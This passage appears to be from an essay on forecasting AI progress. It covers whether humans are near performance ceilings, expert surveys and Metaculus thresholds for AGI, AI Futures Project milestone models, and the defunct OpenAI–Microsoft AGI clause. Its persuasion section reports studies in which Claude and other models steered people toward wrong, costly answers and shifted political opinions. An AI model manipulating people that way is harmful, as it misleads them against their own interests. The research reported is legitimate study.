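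The slow steps may also become shorter. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because developers had to collect experience safely on real roads. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. The two decades therefore reflect how inefficiently machines learned, and a better learner would need less time on the road. That is right about driving, but a better learner can't speed up the events a study has to observe, so a trial that follows patients for two years would still take two years.

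### Whether people are near the ceiling

Speed and copying add little on tasks that people already do nearly as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are many such tasks. They consider chess unusual because human limitations matter so much there. In many other areas, they argue, chance limits performance, and trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

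AI Futures Project accepts that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason to expect the limit to be at the human level. It argues that there is no single human level, since each generation breaks the records of the previous generation's geniuses and better tools keep raising the standard. It suggests that someone in 1980 who thought humans were at the limit of forecasting would have placed that limit at the level of professional pundits. Superforecasters later beat the pundits, and teams of superforecasters did better still. Evolution did not select people for their forecasting scores, so it would be a coincidence if our brains had reached the maximum.

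People could easily be near the limit of what is possible at a task, though it would be a strange coincidence if they were exactly at it. Suppose every event on a list has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. A forecaster who knew all these chances perfectly would still average a Brier score of 0.09. The superforecasters' score of 0.081, which AI models were approaching in late 2025, might be close to the best possible or leave much room for improvement, depending on how predictable the questions were. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is one of the more plausible examples of a task with little room left.

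*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) acknowledges that prediction has limits. Small measurement errors grow over time, and for many kinds of forecast, even a much more intelligent machine would need exponentially more measurements to look further ahead. If the errors in a weather model double every two days, for example, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days.

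Sotala nevertheless doubts that people are close to the ceiling. In a large forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. They did this in their spare time, probably without weighing vastly more factors than anyone else. This is strong evidence that ordinary forecasters were far from the ceiling, but we can't infer from it how far the superforecasters were.

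Evidence about how people forecast gives a better reason to expect that machines could surpass them. When experts imagine how a situation will develop, they can usually handle only about three causes and six stages. One superforecaster, asked whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production, weighed several considerations and then settled on "felt no-ish, 80%". A machine could write out a model of how those considerations affect one another, test it against events and correct it. Teams of forecasters also beat individuals with similar training, even though each member had to read much of the same material and explain ideas in writing. Copies of a program could divide the reading and exchange what they found much faster.

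A task's ceiling can also rise, as it did for weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a proper theory and better instruments. Sotala thinks the behaviour of individual people might become more predictable in the same way. Some events, such as the September 11 attacks, may remain impossible to foresee, though forecasters could predict fairly well how governments would react afterwards.

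### Tests of persuasion

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion more directly in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid participants for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. During the quiz, a chat partner tried to steer participants towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding.

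| Partner's aim | Followed Claude | Followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 89% | 85% |
| The wrong answer | 46% | 35% |

Following bad advice cost the quiz takers money, so this comes close to persuading people against their own interest. Some of them would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, but that applies equally to both kinds of partner. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people.

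*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between models and people, just 0.02 standard deviations. Results varied a good deal between studies, and the model, the type of conversation and the topic together explained most of the variation. Because the average covers both weak and strong systems, it is a poor guide to how persuasive the strong ones are.

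Two large studies that year measured how far chatbots could move political opinions. In one, described in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the previous two elections. In the other, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. Scientific American reported that a model's size and how much it knew about the person made only a slight difference to its persuasiveness. The largest gains came from training and instructing it to present evidence. Extra scale by itself therefore seems to add little to a model's ability to persuade.

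The hardest test is reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems and people argued for policies in typed conversations with members of the British public. The recruited debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion, on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else.

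| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. The highest individual estimate for any of the 275 people was still four points below the AI's. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

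Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a version in which the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, about 51 words every 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world, disappeared. So the AI was superhuman at persuasion because it could supply far more information in the same conversation. This is the clearest case so far of a machine that matches experts in skill and beats them through speed. It also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the debaters may have been near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be in that many words.

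*AI is not normal technology*, another reply to their essay, says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. For persuasion, this is truer of the prediction's spirit than of its exact terms. Changing your mind about a policy or giving to charity isn't clearly against your interest, and the quiz that did cost people money had no trained persuaders. But it would be surprising if professionals were better at misleading people than an AI that beats motivated amateurs at it and beats champion debaters on policy.

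The AI's lead might be smaller in speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people talk at around 150, so they could say more than four times as much aloud in the same time. An AI on the telephone would also have to slow down to a speed the listener could follow.

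## How the choice of threshold changes a forecast

An AI that beats champion debaters when it can write more than they do, but only matches them otherwise, is above one human threshold and level with another. Forecasters also have to choose a threshold, and their choice can move a predicted date by a few months or most of a century.

### Two survey questions that sound alike

In 2016, researchers working with AI Impacts asked people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones. They received 352 replies, a 21% response rate (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). AI Impacts ran larger versions of the survey in 2022 and 2023.

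Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others gave dates for full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability for each.

| Survey | Replies | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
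| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These forecasts are no longer current, since even the latest respondents, whose answers appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), replied before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

The gaps are strange, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, so full automation of jobs shouldn't come later. The questionnaires may explain part of the difference. Before answering the question about all occupations, people gave dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. That probably made them think harder about what would hold machines back. "Every task" is easier to imagine as a long list of short exercises.

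The dates also depended on whether respondents gave a probability for a given year or a year for a given probability. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls such effects "huge" and takes them as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the question.

An easier threshold does not always produce a much earlier forecast. A 2016 survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A 2019 survey asked only when they would be able to do "every or almost every" task that people could do at the time, yet its 50% date was 2060, just a year earlier than in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022)). Among a small group who answered both surveys, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though this could have been chance.

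Respondents do seem to react to a numerical cut-off. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and gave even odds of their reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% would therefore double the forecast wait, because the last nine percentage points would take as long as the previous 68.5.

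The dates also varied by conference, with people at the one devoted to human-level AI expecting faster progress than the others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a more recent survey project, analyses its groups of experts both separately and together. The groups include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy experts.

### Two public forecasting questions

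On the forecasting website Metaculus, nearly two thousand people have predicted when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and about as many have predicted the first "general" one. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a typed Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, score at the 75th percentile of students on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game from less than 100 hours of play.

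According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the stronger question requires a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio. The system must also do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

| Question | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
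| Weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

These forecasts date from the second half of 2026. The stronger definition adds just over three years, which is less than the uncertainty about when machines will meet it. The forecasts can also change quickly. In June 2026, the median for the weaker question was 23 June 2028, almost ten months later than in these forecasts.

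Both questions require a system to pass every test. In a third Metaculus question, 357 people gave a median of 28 months from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Adding that to the forecast date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first "general" AI. Medians from different groups don't really add up like this, but that order is possible, because a superintelligence without a robot good enough to build the model car would fail the stronger test.

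### How the human spread enters a model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids "human level" and compares AI with particular groups of people. Its model of AI progress includes these milestones:

- An automated coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- A superhuman AI researcher matches the company's best human researcher. The company would rather rely on such AIs alone than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI.
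- A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead. The gap between it and the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best and the median one.
- Artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last two milestones are defined by how much human researchers vary in ability. If the best of a thousand researchers is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is three times as far above it, at 9.3. A bell curve would produce such a person about once in 10<sup>20</sup>, so no human has ever been close. The AI Futures Project deals with this by imagining an unlimited supply of researchers from parallel Earths.

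The measure also depends on who belongs to the profession, because if a profession admits only very capable people, its median member is closer to its best. For superintelligence, the project therefore imagines that everyone who took the American SAT exam had trained for the job, and uses the median of that group.

The human spread also affects how fast the model's AI improves. The model treats "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, separately from coding. In December 2025 one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, assumed that the best researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. An AI at 9.3 standard deviations would then have 3.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 51, times the median researcher's taste.

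Better taste speeds up AI research, which produces AI with better taste. Whether this loop gets faster or slower depends on

$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m \,-\, 1},$$

where $b$ is the time each doubling of the research speed-up takes, as a multiple of the time the previous doubling took. If $b$ is below 1, the doublings come faster and faster. The number $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and $m$ is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Lifland's median settings were 0.315 and 0.248, which make each doubling take about 20% longer than the last.

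Because $m$ is proportional to the logarithm of the best researcher's advantage over the median, we can work out what other advantages would imply. The table keeps everything else fixed and leaves out improvements in coding, extra computing power and the model's upper limit on taste.

| Best researcher's advantage over the median | Superintelligent researcher's advantage | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
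|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 2.6 times as long |
| 3.7 times | 51 times | 20% longer |
| 4 times | 64 times | 15% longer |
| 5.3 times | 149 times | About the same |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 18% shorter |

So changing what the forecasters assume about people can turn a slowing process into an accelerating one. They know this number only roughly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had raised it from 3.7 to 4 after learning the results of a forthcoming test of research taste. His colleague Brendan Halstead used 4.35. Pay would suggest a much bigger difference, since the most sought-after AI researchers might earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher, but Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* calls it naive to attribute the whole gap to skill.

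A wider human range makes AI progress faster in this model because the model measures AI's improvement in standard deviations, at a speed estimated from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other tasks. With a wider spread, AI covers the same number of standard deviations a year, but each one is a larger improvement in taste. If AI's taste instead doubled every year whatever the human spread, a wider range would take longer to cross. Going from the median researcher's level to the best one's would take 1.9 years if the best is 3.7 times better, and 3.3 years if the best is 10 times better. Nobody has yet measured research taste well enough to choose between these two assumptions.

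New evidence can still change a forecast more than the choice of threshold does. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, then the forecaster with the earliest dates, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected the milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

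### Milestones in place of human level

Other forecasters have also proposed more specific milestones than human-level AI. Most of them settle some of the four choices and leave others open.

| Milestone | Which humans | Which tasks | Aggregation rule | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | None | Open | Total effect on society | Open |
| Length of task | Skilled people new to the project | Mostly software | A chosen success rate, such as 50% | Counts people's time, not the machine's cost |
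| Automated coder | One company's programmers | That company's coding | Speed of the whole project | 5% of the company's computing |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company's best researcher | Choosing and interpreting experiments, plus coding | Speed of the whole project | 1% of its computing for research, 5% for coding |
| Powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Work done through a computer | "Most relevant fields" | Enough hardware for millions of copies |

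Transformative AI is AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. In a 2020 report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a median arrival date of 2050. The definition doesn't depend on comparing AI with people, and economists could look for the impact in growth, wages and employment. But the same AI might transform a country that lets hospitals and banks use it and do much less in one that doesn't. A government that waited for the growth figures would also learn of the change too late to prepare for it.

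Forecasters can track the length of task that each new model can complete, but they still have to decide what length would be enough. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an AI that succeeds at 80% of month-long tasks could replace a company's programmers, or whether the tasks would have to be 100 years long. By April 2026 he had lowered the requirement from three years to one (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)). If the length doubles every four months, that change brings the forecast date forward by about six months. At that rate, requiring 100-year tasks instead of month-long ones would push the date back by only about three and a half years.

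The shape of the trend can matter much more. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, task length becomes infinite by a certain date, whereas a steady doubling never makes it infinite. The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat people eventually at tasks of any length, so it prefers a trend with ever-shorter doublings. But METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing the setting for how much easier the doublings become could move the project's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

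Kokotajlo also pointed out that the people who did METR's longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, so the human times may not be comparable across the scale.

Partly for these reasons, the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated it at 2. In a simple version of the forecast, the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months until the uplift reaches 20, which he took as the level of an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

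| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift needed | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 32 | 25 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 44 |
| 4 | 20 | 13 |

Raising the threshold to 32, the figure the full model implies, adds less than four months. Uncertainty about the present matters more. The 1.04 is the low end of what METR found in an experiment that probably understated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may have overstated the benefit. When progress is this fast, forecasters may gain more from measuring today's AI properly than from arguing about which threshold to use.

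The "automated coder" and "superhuman AI researcher" thresholds have the most complete definitions in the table, including a budget. A company could in principle test whether its work goes as fast with only AI programmers as with only human ones. But no company is likely to take all its programmers off their work for a fair trial, so outsiders will probably have to infer the answer from surveys and smaller experiments. The threshold also depends on the company, since a firm with mediocre programmers would reach it sooner than a firm with excellent ones.

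In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do remotely. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

This description includes speed and copying, which people who expect machines to be superhuman from the start attribute to running on a computer. Testers can measure the number of copies, their speed and how long they work without help. Being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner is harder to define, since a prize usually rewards one discovery, and an AI could meet the standard in "most relevant fields" while being poor at some of them.

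### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract

The definition of AGI once had legal consequences. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. For years afterwards, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had reached AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

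OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't settle who decides when that has happened. This left room for a dispute with Microsoft, which had a reason to contest an AGI announcement that OpenAI had a reason to make early. The $100 billion profit test that the two companies reportedly agreed on in 2023 could at least be checked against financial accounts.

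In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel could settle a dispute over whether OpenAI had met the definition of AGI, but it would still need a definition to apply.

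The companies dropped the clause six months later. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone.

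The companies had replaced a threshold they might have disputed with dates anyone can check. Just over four months later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the old terms, his remark would have been awkward for both companies, even though it wasn't a formal declaration.

### One date or many

A forecast of the year when AI reaches human level implies that the important changes will happen at about the same time. Genewein and colleagues think this could be wrong, and that AI may instead bring a series of transformative changes across science and technology. If AI transforms drug discovery in 2028, translation in 2029 and building work in 2040, no single date would be much use to people in all three fields.

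Some of these changes may not require AI to cross any new threshold. Genewein and colleagues use the term "cognitive industrialization" for what could happen if today's AI abilities became very cheap and widely available, as manufactured goods did after mechanization. Even if the best models stopped improving, companies could use existing ones for far more work as costs fell. The effects on jobs and politics could be large, but a forecast that only tracked progress toward human-level AI would miss them.

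Genewein and colleagues also warn that when growth is exponential or faster, the uncertainty widens so quickly that a median date may not help people make decisions. The Metaculus forecast for general AI is a mild example, with a median of 2030 but a one in four chance of a date after October 2036.

A single named milestone is still useful, because asking about it in the same words every few years can reveal a change of opinion even when the dates themselves are unreliable. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their forecast for machines doing every task 13 years earlier, and their forecast for machines doing every occupation 48 years earlier. The two forecasts still contradicted each other, but the shift toward earlier dates was useful information for a government that had assumed human-level AI would not arrive until the 2060s.

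A shared name also helps people discuss related events without listing each one. The AI Futures Project avoids "AGI" when it needs precision, but still uses it for the milestones as a group. When it plots how its forecasts have changed since 2021, it uses the term only for AI that can at least match top human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

A single date is most useful for planning if the milestones arrive close together. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years. If that happened, a law that takes three years to pass would have to be ready for the whole sequence at once. In the other 40% of cases, people might live for years with AI that can do all of a company's programming but is not yet superhuman at everything else. Plans for schools or pensions would then need a different date for each kind of work.
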